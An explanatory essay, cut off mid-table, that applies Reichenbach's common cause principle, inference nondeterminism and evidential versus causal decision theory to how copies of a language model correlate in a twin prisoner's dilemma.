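# Whether shared weights, prompt and seed screen off the outputs of copies of a neural network

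## Common causes, copies of a model, and the choice that depends on them

A language model is a neural network that continues text. How it continues a given text depends on its weights, which are numbers set by training. Because weights are data, the same model can run on many machines at once. An instance is one run of a network on one input, and two instances are copies if they use the same weights.

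Copies of a model tend to give the same output without communicating because they share the same weights, often the same prompt (the text the network receives), and sometimes the same seed (a number that fixes the random draws used to pick words). Philosophers of science explain correlations of this kind with the common cause principle. Decision theorists have argued since the 1960s over how an agent should act when its choice correlates with something it cannot influence. Both discussions apply when a copy has to choose an action whose payoff depends on another copy's choice.

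### Reichenbach's principle

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's older entry *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* opens with the example of two geysers about a mile apart that erupt at irregular intervals, but nearly always at the same time. The natural guess is that the timing isn't luck and that something earlier, perhaps in a source that feeds both geysers, sets off both eruptions. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, made this guess precise in *The Direction of Time*, published in 1956, after his death.

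Let A and B be the two eruptions, and write P(A | C) for the probability of A given C. The two events are correlated when they occur together more often than independent events would:

P(A & B) > P(A) × P(B)

Suppose that neither event causes the other. Reichenbach held that there is then an earlier event C, the common cause, which satisfies four conditions:

- P(A & B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)
- P(A & B | not-C) = P(A | not-C) × P(B | not-C)
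- P(A | C) > P(A | not-C)
- P(B | C) > P(B | not-C)

The two equations mean that C screens off A from B. Once an observer knows whether C occurred, learning whether one geyser erupted does not change the probability that the other did. The inequalities mean that C makes each eruption more probable. If the probability of C is strictly between 0 and 1, the four conditions together entail the correlation, and in this sense a common cause explains it.

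Reichenbach's example was a travelling theatre troupe, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's newer *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) assigns probabilities to it. The leading man and the leading lady eat at the same restaurants, where the food is bad one night in ten. Each falls ill with probability 0.8 after bad food and 0.1 on other nights, so each one's overall probability of illness is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17. If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill with probability 0.17², or 0.0289. The actual probability is 0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.073, about two and a half times as high. The correlation arises entirely from combining the two kinds of night, because his probability of illness is 0.8 on bad-food nights and 0.1 on other nights, whether or not she is ill.

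If the food were bad every night, there would be no mix of good and bad nights to produce a correlation. The encyclopedia's supplement *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* gives the example of atoms, which cannot produce a correlation in the probabilistic sense, however much they explain, because they are always present. This matters for copies of a model because their shared weights are a cause with only one possible value to somebody who knows them.

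Reichenbach claimed that a screening factor exists, not that every common cause screens off its effects. The older entry gives the example of two commuters who do not know each other and usually catch the same train. Both dislike full trains and like a dining car. If we hold fixed that the train is full, their choices still correlate, because both men also respond to the dining car. The correlation vanishes only if we also hold fixed whether there is a dining car, and it then vanishes in all four combinations of the two facts. The natural repair is to let the common cause consist of several quantities with many possible values, and to require independence given every combination of them. Glymour, in *As Time Goes By*, finds Reichenbach's wording ambiguous between this requirement and a weaker one, under which independence has to hold only for specific values. The stronger requirement is more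 useful for neural networks, because weights can take an enormous number of values, and a claim that they screen off two outputs would help little if it failed for the weights a model has.

Sometimes two effects remain correlated even after we condition on their obvious common cause, and no earlier factor removes the correlation. Nancy Cartwright imagined a factory whose process yields a chemical with probability 0.8, by pure chance, and releases a pollutant exactly when it yields the chemical. Given that the process has started, both substances appear with probability 0.8, whereas independence would require 0.64. Clark Glymour objected that no such factory exists. Even if he is right, the example shows that screening off can fail when a single chance event, later than the common cause, produces both effects. Two copies of a model that draw their random numbers separately share no such event.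 If they use the same seed, they do share their draws, but the seed is an earlier factor that we can hold fixed.

The causal Markov condition, used in causal modelling, generalises Reichenbach's idea. It applies to a graph in which each variable is a point, an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect, and there are no loops. Under the condition, a variable is independent of everything it does not affect, once its direct causes are held fixed. It follows that if two variables correlate and neither influences the other, they have common causes in the graph, and the full set of these screens them off. A theorem of Judea Pearl and Thomas Verma gives some reason to expect the condition to hold. It shows that the condition holds if each variable is a function of its direct causes and a leftover influence from outside the graph, and the leftover influences are independent of one another.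 But as the 2020 entry notes, this supports the condition less than it seems to, because leftover influences are usually assumed to be independent on the ground that they have no common cause, which is close to assuming Reichenbach's principle.

### How an instance produces an output

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes the steps. The network takes the tokens so far and computes a raw score for every token in a fixed vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Neither step involves randomness. In the paper's toy example, a customer-support agent has four possible next tokens, and their scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 become probabilities of about 0.637, 0.202, 0.142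 and 0.019.

A separate procedure, the decoder, then picks the token. A greedy decoder always picks the most probable one. A sampling decoder lays the probabilities end to end along the interval from 0 to 1, draws a number u between 0 and 1, and picks the token whose stretch contains u. In the toy example, u = 0.70 selects the second token, whose stretch runs from 0.637 to 0.839. The chosen token is added to the text, and the network computes new scores.

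The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic algorithm whose whole stream of numbers follows from the seed. Before the seed is set, an output is a draw from a distribution that the weights, prompt and decoder settings determine. Once the seed is set, the output is a function of its inputs, and another run under matched conditions reproduces it. Hydari and Iqbal prove this for two replicas by induction. If the replicas have the same text so far, they compute the same probabilities for the next token, and if their generators are in the same state, they draw the same random number u. They therefore pick the same token, so their texts remain equal and the argument repeats for the next token.

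When an instance has to choose between two actions, most of this detail can be summarized by one number, the output probability p. This is the chance that a model with given weights and a given prompt produces a particular action, such as cooperating, when sampled with a fresh seed. Greedy decoding under controlled conditions makes p either 0 or 1.

The induction requires controlled conditions because equal texts must yield exactly equal scores, and on ordinary servers they often do not. Computers round, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result slightly, and on many servers that order depends on how many requests the machine is processing together. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines gave a large Qwen model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with greedy decoding, and got 80 different completions. All of them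 agreed for the first 102 tokens and diverged at the next, where 992 went on to give his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the company substituted routines whose results do not vary with the size of the batch, all 1,000 completions were identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors also cause significant differences. Weights, prompt and seed therefore determine an output only where hardware and software treat the two runs alike. Otherwise, the conditions of each run are also causes of its output.

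People use "the same AI" for several relations other than identical weights. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* distinguishes, among others, models from one pretraining run, actions that share context, and processes that share a memory bank. Two models fine-tuned from a common base have different weights, so their instances are not copies in the sense used here. Copies also need not share a prompt. If one model plays both the debater and the judge in a debate, those two instances are copies even if their outputs have little to do with each other.

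### A prisoner's dilemma between copies

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and its copy each choose to cooperate or defect without communicating. The payoffs are as follows, with the agent's payoff first in each cell.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Agent defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) ranks the outcomes of this prisoner's dilemma, from best to worst, as defecting against a cooperator, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating against a defector. If these outcomes are worth 2, 1, 0 and −1, defecting earns exactly one unit more than cooperating whatever the copy does. But two copies that act alike get 1 each if they cooperate and 0 each if they defect.

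*A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023) draws the ordinary prisoner's dilemma as a causal graph with a node for the common causes of both decisions. For human players, this node might represent a decision theory course that both took at college, or a briefing before the game. For copies of a model, it represents the weights, plus the prompt and seed if the copies share them.

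An agent who follows evidential decision theory chooses the act that has the highest expected value given that she chooses it. She compares how well she would expect to do on learning that she had cooperated with how well she would expect to do on learning that she had defected. If her act is strong evidence about the copy's act, she cooperates; if it is no evidence, she defects and takes the extra unit. The correlation between the two acts need not be perfect, and the agents need not be copies. Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a prisoner who is 80% confident that her partner, a person much like her, will choose as she does. With the prison terms Schwarz uses, she can expect 2.4 years if she stays silent and 4 if she confesses, so by evidential decision theory she should stay silent.

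Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The agent's choice does not affect its copy's, so it evaluates both acts using the same probability that the copy cooperates, and defecting has an expected value one unit higher whatever that probability is. Many decision theorists accept this conclusion even for a perfect copy, according to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). The paper rejects it because an agent whose opponent is guaranteed to make the same choice would do better by cooperating. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) develops a rival theory from that objection, in which the agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its computation everywhere that computation runs, and so cooperates with its copy.

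### Chance and credence

The 80% in Schwarz's example measures the prisoner's own confidence and is not a property of the partner, who may already have made up her mind. Such a degree of belief is called a credence. It differs from a chance, which is the probability that a process produces an outcome, regardless of what anyone believes. For example, a model's output probability for cooperating might be 0.7. An observer who has never seen the model at work may have a credence of 0.5 that a new instance will cooperate, while an observer who has read that instance's output has a credence of 1 or 0. The model's output probability is 0.7 in both cases.

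Objective probabilities and credences are easy to confuse because the same formulas apply to both. The 2020 Stanford entry states Reichenbach's principle for objective probability, whereas Schwarz defines the expected values of both decision theories with credences. Showing that weights, prompt and seed screen off two outputs from each other is a result about objective probability. It is relevant to an evidential agent's choice only if the outputs are also independent in her credences, which requires her to reason with the actual values of those causes. If she is unsure of them, she must divide her credence among the possible values. This is why, in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, evidential decision theory cannot reach a decision in the prisoner's dilemma without explicit probabilities for the possible common causes.

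This is harder for a player who has not yet decided. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) considers a player, Alice, who is early in her deliberations and thinks she is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Evidential decision theory may recommend that she cooperate if she takes her own act as a sign of what the other player will do. An instance of a language model partway through its reasoning is in much the same position, but it faces a complication that Alice does not. To treat its copy's output as independent of its own, it would need to hold fixed the weights and prompt, which also determine how likely it is to cooperate and, together with the seed, whether it will. Even with access to all of these, it may still not know what it will do. The shared causes may well screen off the two outputs from each other, but it is unclear whether an instance that has not yet decided can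 use this in its own reasoning.

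## How weights, prompt and seed screen off the outputs

An instance's output depends on its weights W, its prompt X, its seed S and its runtime conditions R. The runtime conditions include the type of processor, the number format, and how many requests the machine is handling together. If we leave nothing out, the output Y is a function of these inputs:

Y = f(W, X, S, R)

Hydari and Iqbal write one step of an AI agent in almost the same way. The decoder also has settings, chiefly the temperature, a number that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before the draw. In their toy example, the most probable token has a probability of 0.637 at temperature 1, 0.869 at temperature 0.5 and 0.453 at temperature 2. We assume that both copies have the same settings, so we can treat the settings as part of f.

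The prompt has to mean every token the network receives, including text the user never sees. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, noticed that a Llama 3.2 model's template inserts the date. When a series of tests ran past midnight, supposedly identical requests had different prompts, and the change could be mistaken for a hardware effect on up to 37.6% of them.

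Let A be the event that the first copy cooperates, and B the event that the second does. The probabilities below are chances, which an outside observer could estimate by running the model many times.

### When the copies share a seed

Suppose that the two copies have all four inputs in common, and let C be a full statement of their values. Given C, there is only one output that f can return, so P(A | C) is either 1 or 0. The product rule for screening off then follows in both cases:

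- If P(A | C) = 1, then A and B both occur whenever B does, so P(A & B | C) = P(B | C) = 1 × P(B | C).
- If P(A | C) = 0, then A and B never both occur, so P(A & B | C) = 0 = 0 × P(B | C).

An event with a chance of 0 or 1 is independent of every other event, so this argument would also work if B were the event that it rains in Lisbon tomorrow. Weights, prompt, seed and runtime conditions therefore screen off the two outputs from each other, but in a degenerate sense, because they leave no variation in either output that could correlate with anything.

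In *The Common Cause Principle*, Arntzenius (1993) considers two events in a deterministic world. They can occur or fail to occur in four combinations, and the world's possible states at any other time, earlier or later, divide into four sets, one for each combination. Within each set, the events are trivially uncorrelated. A log file that records both outputs after the runs have finished therefore screens them off as well as the seed does, although it causes neither. Screening off of this kind is thus poor evidence that a factor is a cause.

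The degenerate case has another odd feature. Screening off has a second formulation, P(B | A & C) = P(B | C). Hofer-Szabó, in *The Reichenbachian Common Cause*, proves the two formulations equivalent, but the proof divides by the chance of the event we condition on. Suppose that C makes the first copy cooperate, and ask how likely the second copy is to cooperate given C and given that the first copy defected:

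P(B | not-A & C) = P(B & not-A & C) / P(not-A & C) = 0 / 0

The ratio is undefined. It would be wrong to say either that the second copy would still cooperate or that it would defect too, because the probabilities favour neither answer. An observer who has seen the output will never need this ratio, but an instance weighing its options might want it.

If the weights and prompt are fixed and both copies get the same freshly drawn seed, they always act alike. When each cooperates with probability 0.8, both cooperate with probability 0.8, while independence would require 0.64. Cartwright's imaginary factory has the same numbers. Hofer-Szabó notes that when a cause gives each of two effects a probability of 0.8, the probability of both can lie anywhere from 0.64, where the cause screens them off, to 0.8, where they always occur together. Copies with separate seeds are at the bottom of this range.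 If a server gave both copies the same seed in half of all runs, the probability that both cooperate would be 0.72.

A factor that carries less information than the seed cannot screen off two outputs that always agree while leaving each of them uncertain. Hofer-Szabó credits this result for two-valued common causes to Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science, and the same reasoning covers copies and factors with many values. Let Z be any factor that screens off A from B, with possible values z.

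1. The copies always act alike, so P(A & not-B) = 0.
2. Since Z screens off the outputs, P(A & not-B) is the sum over all z of P(z) × P(A | z) × (1 − P(B | z)).
3. No term in this sum is negative, so every term is zero. For each z with a positive chance, either P(A | z) = 0 or P(B | z) = 1.
4. Because the copies always act alike, P(A | z) = P(B | z), so both are 0 or both are 1.

With a shared seed, then, only the degenerate kind of screening off is possible. For a given model and prompt, knowing whether the seed leads to cooperation is enough for this, even without knowing the exact seed.

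A shared seed can also link copies that receive different prompts. Suppose each copy makes its choice with a single token, which the decoder selects by drawing a number u uniformly between 0 and 1. Under one prompt, the copy cooperates if u is below 0.9, and under the other, it cooperates if u is below 0.7. If both copies draw the same u, they both cooperate with probability 0.7, compared with 0.63 if the draws were independent. This link is fragile because copies that write different amounts of text before choosing will use different draws from the random stream when they choose.

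### When each copy has its own seed

Draw the two seeds independently, and keep the runtime conditions fixed for now. Given the weights and the prompt, the first copy's output depends only on its own seed, and so does the second's. Functions of independent variables are independent, so

P(A & B | W, X) = P(A | W, X) × P(B | W, X) = p × p = p²

This time screening off is not degenerate, because when p is strictly between 0 and 1, either copy may defect, and if the first one does, the second still cooperates with probability p. The seeds correspond to the leftover influences in Pearl and Verma's theorem. For most systems, people have to assume that such influences are independent, but whoever runs a model can draw the seeds independently.

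To see how shared weights create a correlation, imagine an operator who has two models. On a certain prompt, the cooperative model cooperates with probability 0.9 and the uncooperative model with probability 0.1. The operator tosses a fair coin to choose one of them, then runs two copies of it on that prompt with separate seeds. Each copy cooperates with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If the outputs were independent, both would cooperate with probability 0.25. The actual figure is

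P(A & B) = 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.405 + 0.005 = 0.41

The probability that both copies defect is also 0.41, so the probability that they differ is 0.18. Over many repetitions, the second copy cooperates in 82% of the runs in which the first cooperates and in 18% of the runs in which the first defects. But among the runs in which the coin selected the cooperative model, the second copy cooperates 90% of the time whatever the first one did, so both cooperate in 81% of those runs (0.9 squared).

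Let C now be the event that the coin selects the cooperative model. Reichenbach's four conditions all hold:

- P(A & B | C) = 0.81 = 0.9 × 0.9
- P(A & B | not-C) = 0.01 = 0.1 × 0.1
- P(A | C) = 0.9, which exceeds P(A | not-C) = 0.1
- P(B | C) = 0.9, which exceeds P(B | not-C) = 0.1

The coin toss also comes before both outputs, neither output influences the other, and C has a chance strictly between 0 and 1, as the principle requires.

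Hofer-Szabó derives a formula for the amount by which a common cause raises the probability of both effects above the independent figure:

P(A & B) − P(A) × P(B) = P(C) × P(not-C) × [P(A | C) − P(A | not-C)] × [P(B | C) − P(B | not-C)]

In the example this excess is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16, the difference between 0.41 and 0.25. If we count cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, the excess is the covariance of the two outputs. Each output has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the correlation coefficient is 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64. By the same calculation, each output has a correlation of 0.8 with the choice of model. The outputs are therefore less correlated with each other (0.64, which is 0.8 squared) than with the choice of model. Hofer-Szabó reports a proof by Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti that any common cause that screens off its effects has a larger covariance with each effect than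 the effects have with each other.

By the same formula, the excess shrinks as the choice of model becomes more predictable. If the coin selects the cooperative model 99% of the time, the excess falls to 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.64, or about 0.006. When the choice is certain, the excess is zero, even though the weights still influence both outputs just as much.

### Many sets of weights and a varying prompt

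Real weights have far more than two possible values. Let p(w) be the probability that a copy with weights w cooperates on a given prompt, and let m be the average of p(w) over every set of weights that might have been in use, with each set counted in proportion to its probability. When the copies have separate seeds, we can derive the dependence between them in three steps.

1. P(A) is the sum over w of P(w) × p(w), which is m. P(B) is also m.
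2. For each w the outputs are independent, so P(A & B) is the sum over w of P(w) × p(w)², the average of p².
3. The excess P(A & B) − P(A) × P(B) is therefore the average of p² minus m², which is the variance of p.

Since a variance cannot be negative, uncertainty over which weights the copies share never makes them less likely to agree than they would be if their choices were independent. If every possible set of weights gives the same p, this uncertainty has no effect on their agreement. For example, if two models each cooperate half the time on this prompt, using a coin toss to pick which one both copies run produces no correlation between the copies' choices, even if the models differ in almost everything else. If instead p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, its variance is 1/12, and both copies cooperate with probability 1/3 instead of 1/4.

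When two copies have different prompts, each set of weights gives one output probability per prompt, and the excess is the covariance of these probabilities across sets of weights. This covariance can be negative, for example if some models cooperate under the first prompt and defect under the second, while others do the reverse.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that a common cause with many values may fail to screen off its effects from one another if we group some of those values together. Arntzenius likewise sees no reason to expect that dividing the values into two groups will be enough. The same problem arises for copies if we fix the weights but let the prompt vary.

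Suppose a second fair coin decides whether both copies receive a formal or a casual version of the prompt. The cooperative model cooperates with probability 0.9 on the formal version and 0.7 on the casual one, and the uncooperative model with probability 0.1 and 0.3. If we fix the weights at those of the cooperative model, each copy cooperates with probability 0.8. Both cooperate with probability 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.49 = 0.65, slightly more than the 0.8² = 0.64 we would get if their outputs were independent. The table gives the corresponding figures for each set of inputs we might hold fixed. Fixed weights are always those of the cooperative model, and a fixed prompt is always the formal version.

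| Held fixed | Each copy cooperates | Both, if independent | Both, with separate seeds | Both, with a shared seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| Weights | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| Weights and prompt | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| Weights, prompt and seeds | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |

The copies' outputs become independent once we fix the weights and prompt, unless the copies share a seed, in which case we must fix the seed too. In the last row, each copy's output is fully determined, so the probability that both cooperate equals the product of their separate probabilities whether or not they share a seed.

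If several combinations of weights and prompt give the same probability p of cooperating, we can treat them as one, because two separately seeded copies will both cooperate with probability p² whichever combination is in use. Knowing p is therefore enough to screen off the two copies' outputs from each other, even without knowing the weights.

### Why identical requests can still differ

Runtime conditions, which we have held fixed so far, vary on real servers. Rounding can then change the output even under greedy decoding, which providers usually offer as temperature zero, because rounding can make a sum depend on the order of additions. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ yields 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1 yields 0.1.

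On a server that handles requests in batches, other people's traffic can change the rounding of a request, because the number of rows in a batch affects how the software divides up the sums. Thinking Machines multiplied one row by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, and got different results for that row. When the company multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor, it got identical bits every time. It argues that a common explanation for varying results, that parallel processors add up their partial results in whatever order they finish, is mostly wrong for language models.

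In the company's Feynman test, the most common of the 1,000 completions appeared only 78 times, so two completions picked at random matched in full less than 8% of the time. Small differences early in a text grow, because each new token becomes part of the input for the next.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) measured how often batching changes a model's top-scoring next token. When a small Qwen model processed the same sequences alone and in batches of 32, the top-scoring token differed at 62 of 32,640 positions, or 0.19%. It never differed between repeated runs without batching. All 62 changes were among the 1,405 positions where the two highest scores were less than 0.05 apart. The paper describes the disturbance as a small set of arithmetic paths rather than random noise, and batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave exactly the same statistics. With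 some text lengths, the batch size had no effect.

Hardware and number format also affect the outputs. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups that combined two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes. For one reasoning model on a set of mathematics problems, the outputs diverged at some point on more than 90% of the examples with bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, and on 2.2% with 32-bit numbers. Cooper and colleagues compared the raw results of matrix multiplications on three types of processor. Even with 32-bit arithmetic, the manufacturer's standard routines did not give bit-identical results on all three in any of the seven cases tested, whereas routines with a fixed order of addition did in all seven.

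At temperatures above zero, the batch can also affect the random draws. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a fix for SGLang, a program that serves language models. The fix computes the random numbers directly from a seed attached to each request and uses routines whose results do not depend on the batch. In tests of 50 trials, the normal mode gave as many as 18 different outputs for one prompt, while the deterministic mode always gave one. Setting the same seed on an ordinary server may therefore not be enough to make two copies share their draws.

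### Whether copies share the noise

Whether two copies share rounding errors depends on where and when they run. Two identical requests in the same batch have the same batch size. According to Thinking Machines, most matrix-multiplication libraries also give a row the same result wherever it sits in the batch, although a technique called stream-k does not. Copies that stay in one batch will therefore usually share their rounding errors and, with greedy decoding, produce the same text. Copies on different machines, or on one machine at different times, run in separate batches. If the traffic on them varies independently, the rounding differences act much like separate seeds.

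In the Feynman test, 8 in 1,000 completions contained "New York City". Suppose that this frequency is the probability of such a completion. Two runs would then both produce one with probability 0.008², about 1 in 16,000, if their conditions were independent, and with probability 0.008, or 1 in 125, if they shared all their conditions.

Many real cases will fall between these extremes. Two servers may both be busy at the same hour, or use the same type of processor. If the weights and prompt are fixed and the copies have separate seeds, each copy cooperates with a probability q(r) that depends on its runtime conditions r. The derivation for many sets of weights then applies, with runtime conditions in place of weights. The probability that both copies cooperate exceeds its value under independence by the covariance between the two copies' values of q. This covariance is zero if their conditions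 are independent, and equals the variance of q if their conditions are the same. I expect it to be tiny in most cases when the model samples its tokens. For example, if quiet and busy periods are equally likely and give q values of 0.91 and 0.89, two copies in the same period both cooperate with probability 0.8101 instead of 0.81.

Greedy decoding can make the effect much larger, because q(r) is then always 0 or 1. Suppose the scores for the two actions are so close that a model cooperates in quiet periods and defects in busy ones. If the two kinds of period are equally common, copies that run in the same period both cooperate half the time, while copies that run in independent periods both cooperate a quarter of the time. The runtime conditions now play the role of the seed, so fixing the weights and prompt no longer screens off the outputs of copies that share those conditions. Fixing the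 conditions as well screens them off, but only because it determines each copy's output.

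## How uncertainty about the shared weights makes one output evidence about the other

The probabilities in the previous section were chances, but an instance choosing between cooperating and defecting has only its credences. Suppose it is one of the two separately seeded copies in the coin-toss example. It knows the operator's procedure but not how the coin landed, so it doesn't know whether it runs on the cooperative model (p = 0.9) or the uncooperative one (p = 0.1).

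### Sameness and value

At first the instance gives each model a credence of 0.5. Its own act is evidence about which model it runs on. By Bayes' rule, its credence in the cooperative model, given that it cooperates, is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

The copy has the same weights, so given that the instance cooperates, its credence that the copy cooperates is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Given that it defects, its credence in the cooperative model drops to 0.1, and its credence that the copy cooperates is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

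Here p is the probability that a run of this model cooperates. If the operator tells the instance that p is 0.9, its credence that the copy cooperates becomes 0.9, whether the instance itself cooperates or defects. One run in ten defects, and the instance's own defection doesn't make the copy's seed any more likely to lead to defection.

With payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1, this changes what evidential decision theory recommends. Before the instance learns p, cooperating has an expected value of 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64 and defecting has an expected value of 2 × 0.18 = 0.36, so it should cooperate. Once it learns that p is 0.9, cooperating is worth 0.8 and defecting 1.8, so it should defect. If it had learned that p is 0.1, the values would have been −0.8 and 0.2, and it should also defect. The instance knows in advance that it would defect whichever value it learned, but it still cooperates while it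 doesn't know p.

The first instance's act is evidence about the second's because the first knows that they have the same weights. If the operator tossed a separate coin for each instance, the first one's act would be evidence only about its own model, and its credence that the other cooperates would stay at 0.5. Suppose the instance has credence s that one coin chose both models and 1 − s that there were two coins. Its credence that the other instance cooperates is then 0.5 + 0.32s if it cooperates and 0.5 − 0.32s if it defects. The expected payoff is 0.64s for cooperating and 1 − 0.64s for defecting, so cooperating is better only if s is above about 0.78, and an instance that merely suspects its opponent is a copy should defect here.

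### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

An instance rarely has a list of candidate models with their output probabilities. A theorem by the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti shows that the instance can reason about an unknown p from a much simpler judgement, which he called exchangeability.

Credences about a long series of runs of one model on one prompt, each with a fresh seed, are exchangeable if the order of the runs makes no difference to them. For example, two cooperations followed by a defection must be as credible as a defection followed by two cooperations. Caves, Fuchs and Schack (2001), in *Unknown Quantum States*, also require that the series can be extended to any length without losing this symmetry. Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, states the theorem that exchangeable beliefs about an infinite series of two-valued outcomes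 can be represented as mixtures of independent coin-tossing experiments. Anyone with such beliefs can therefore reason as if a single coin with a fixed but unknown bias produced all the outcomes, and divide their credence among the possible biases.

Caves and colleagues, who hold that probabilities are always states of knowledge, value the theorem because it removes the need to believe in an unknown probability. Copies of a model are less puzzling, because the weights and prompt do determine a number p. On de Finetti's view, a person can still be uncertain about p and assign probabilities to its value, even though it is already determined. The Bayesian Spectacles blog post *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)* quotes his 1974 preface, in which he allows the uncertainty to concern something that a person could compute but is unwilling or unable to.

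The requirement that the series can be extended rules out some arrangements that look symmetrical. Caves and colleagues give the example of two binary outcomes that always differ, with both orders equally likely. Swapping them leaves the probabilities unchanged, but no third outcome could differ from both. An operator could produce such a pair by drawing a random number u for one copy and giving the other 1 − u. If p is 0.5 and each copy chooses with a single token, the copies will always make opposite choices. An evidential agent that knew this would defect, since it would expect 2 from defecting and −1 from cooperating. Giving the copies independent seeds rules out this arrangement.

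Schwarz, in *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?*, doubts that rational credences ought to have the symmetry that the theorem assumes. An outside observer of copies has good reason for symmetrical credences, because the runs have the same weights and prompt and the operator draws their seeds in the same way. An instance in the middle of its reasoning may have grounds to treat the two runs differently, because it can see the text it has written so far but not its copy's. For an instance that has not yet written anything, the two runs are symmetrical.

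The outputs are independent given p, whatever p is, but an instance that doesn't know p should still treat them as dependent. Under each of the two models the outputs are independent, but an instance that doesn't know which one it runs on has to average over both, and this makes one output evidence about the other. O'Neill (2009), in *Exchangeability, Correlation, and Bayes’ Effect*, shows that exchangeable outcomes are independent in a Bayesian's credences only if she knows the value that governs them. If she doesn't, her credences about p determine how strong the dependence is. O'Neill says that frequentist statisticians, by contrast, treat p as an unknown constant and regard repeated outcomes as independent whatever its value. Yet they also use past outcomes to estimate p and predict new ones, so in practice they treat the outcomes as dependent.

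### The strength of the correlation

Let m and v be the mean and variance of p under the instance's credences. As before, A is the event that the instance cooperates, and B is the event that its copy does.

The earlier derivation for many sets of weights carries over from chances to credences. The instance has credence m in each of A and B and credence m² + v in both together, so the covariance of the two acts is v. Each act has a variance of m(1 − m), and the correlation between them is therefore

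r = v / (m(1 − m))

O'Neill derives the same formula from a theorem that covers any exchangeable series. It has a useful reading. The average of p(1 − p) is m − (m² + v), which equals m(1 − m) − v, and hence

m(1 − m) = v + the average of p(1 − p)

The variance of the instance's act thus has two parts: v, which comes from the instance's uncertainty about p and would disappear if it learned p, and the variance from sampling, which would remain. The correlation r is v divided by the total variance.

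Dividing the credence in both events by m gives the credence that the copy cooperates if the instance does. A similar step gives the credence if the instance defects:

- P(B | A) = (m² + v) / m = r + (1 − r)m
- P(B | not-A) = (m − m² − v) / (1 − m) = (1 − r)m

The difference between these is r, so r is also how much the instance's own act shifts its credence about its copy. In the two-model example, r is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64.

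Statisticians often describe credences about an unknown probability with a Beta(a, b) distribution, whose density at p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1). If a and b are both 1, the distribution is uniform. If both are below 1, it is U-shaped, with most of the credence near 0 and 1, and if both are large, it is a narrow hump. Its mean is a / (a + b) and its variance is ab / ((a + b)²(a + b + 1)). Since m(1 − m) = ab / (a + b)², dividing leaves

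r = 1 / (a + b + 1)

The effect of an instance's act on its credence about its copy depends only on the sum of a and b. With a Beta(50, 50) prior, the instance is fairly sure that p, the probability of the act, is near 0.5, and its credence that its copy acts is less than one percentage point higher if it acts itself than if it doesn't. With Beta(0.1, 0.1), the mean is still 0.5, but the difference is 83 points.

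### When evidential decision theory cooperates

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, a 2026 LessWrong post about a training experiment on the language model Kimi K2.6, gives a rule for these decisions in its notes. The post omits the derivation, which is short for the payoffs used here.

1. If the instance cooperates, it gets 1 if the copy cooperates and −1 otherwise. Cooperating is worth P(B | A) − (1 − P(B | A)) = 2P(B | A) − 1.
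2. If it defects, it gets 2 if the copy cooperates and 0 otherwise. Defecting is worth 2P(B | not-A).
3. Cooperating is worth more if P(B | A) − P(B | not-A) is greater than 1/2.
4. That difference is r. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends cooperating if r is greater than 1/2, that is, if uncertainty about p accounts for more than half of the variance of the act.

With these payoffs, the threshold doesn't depend on the mean m. It is the same whether an instance assigns a 95% or a 5% probability to cooperating.

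The post applies the rule to four sets of credences, each with a mean of 0.5, so the act's variance is 0.25 and the threshold for v is 0.125. For a Beta distribution, applying the rule is equivalent to checking whether a + b is less than 1.

| Credences about p | v | r | Copy cooperates if the instance does | Copy cooperates if the instance defects | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Choice |
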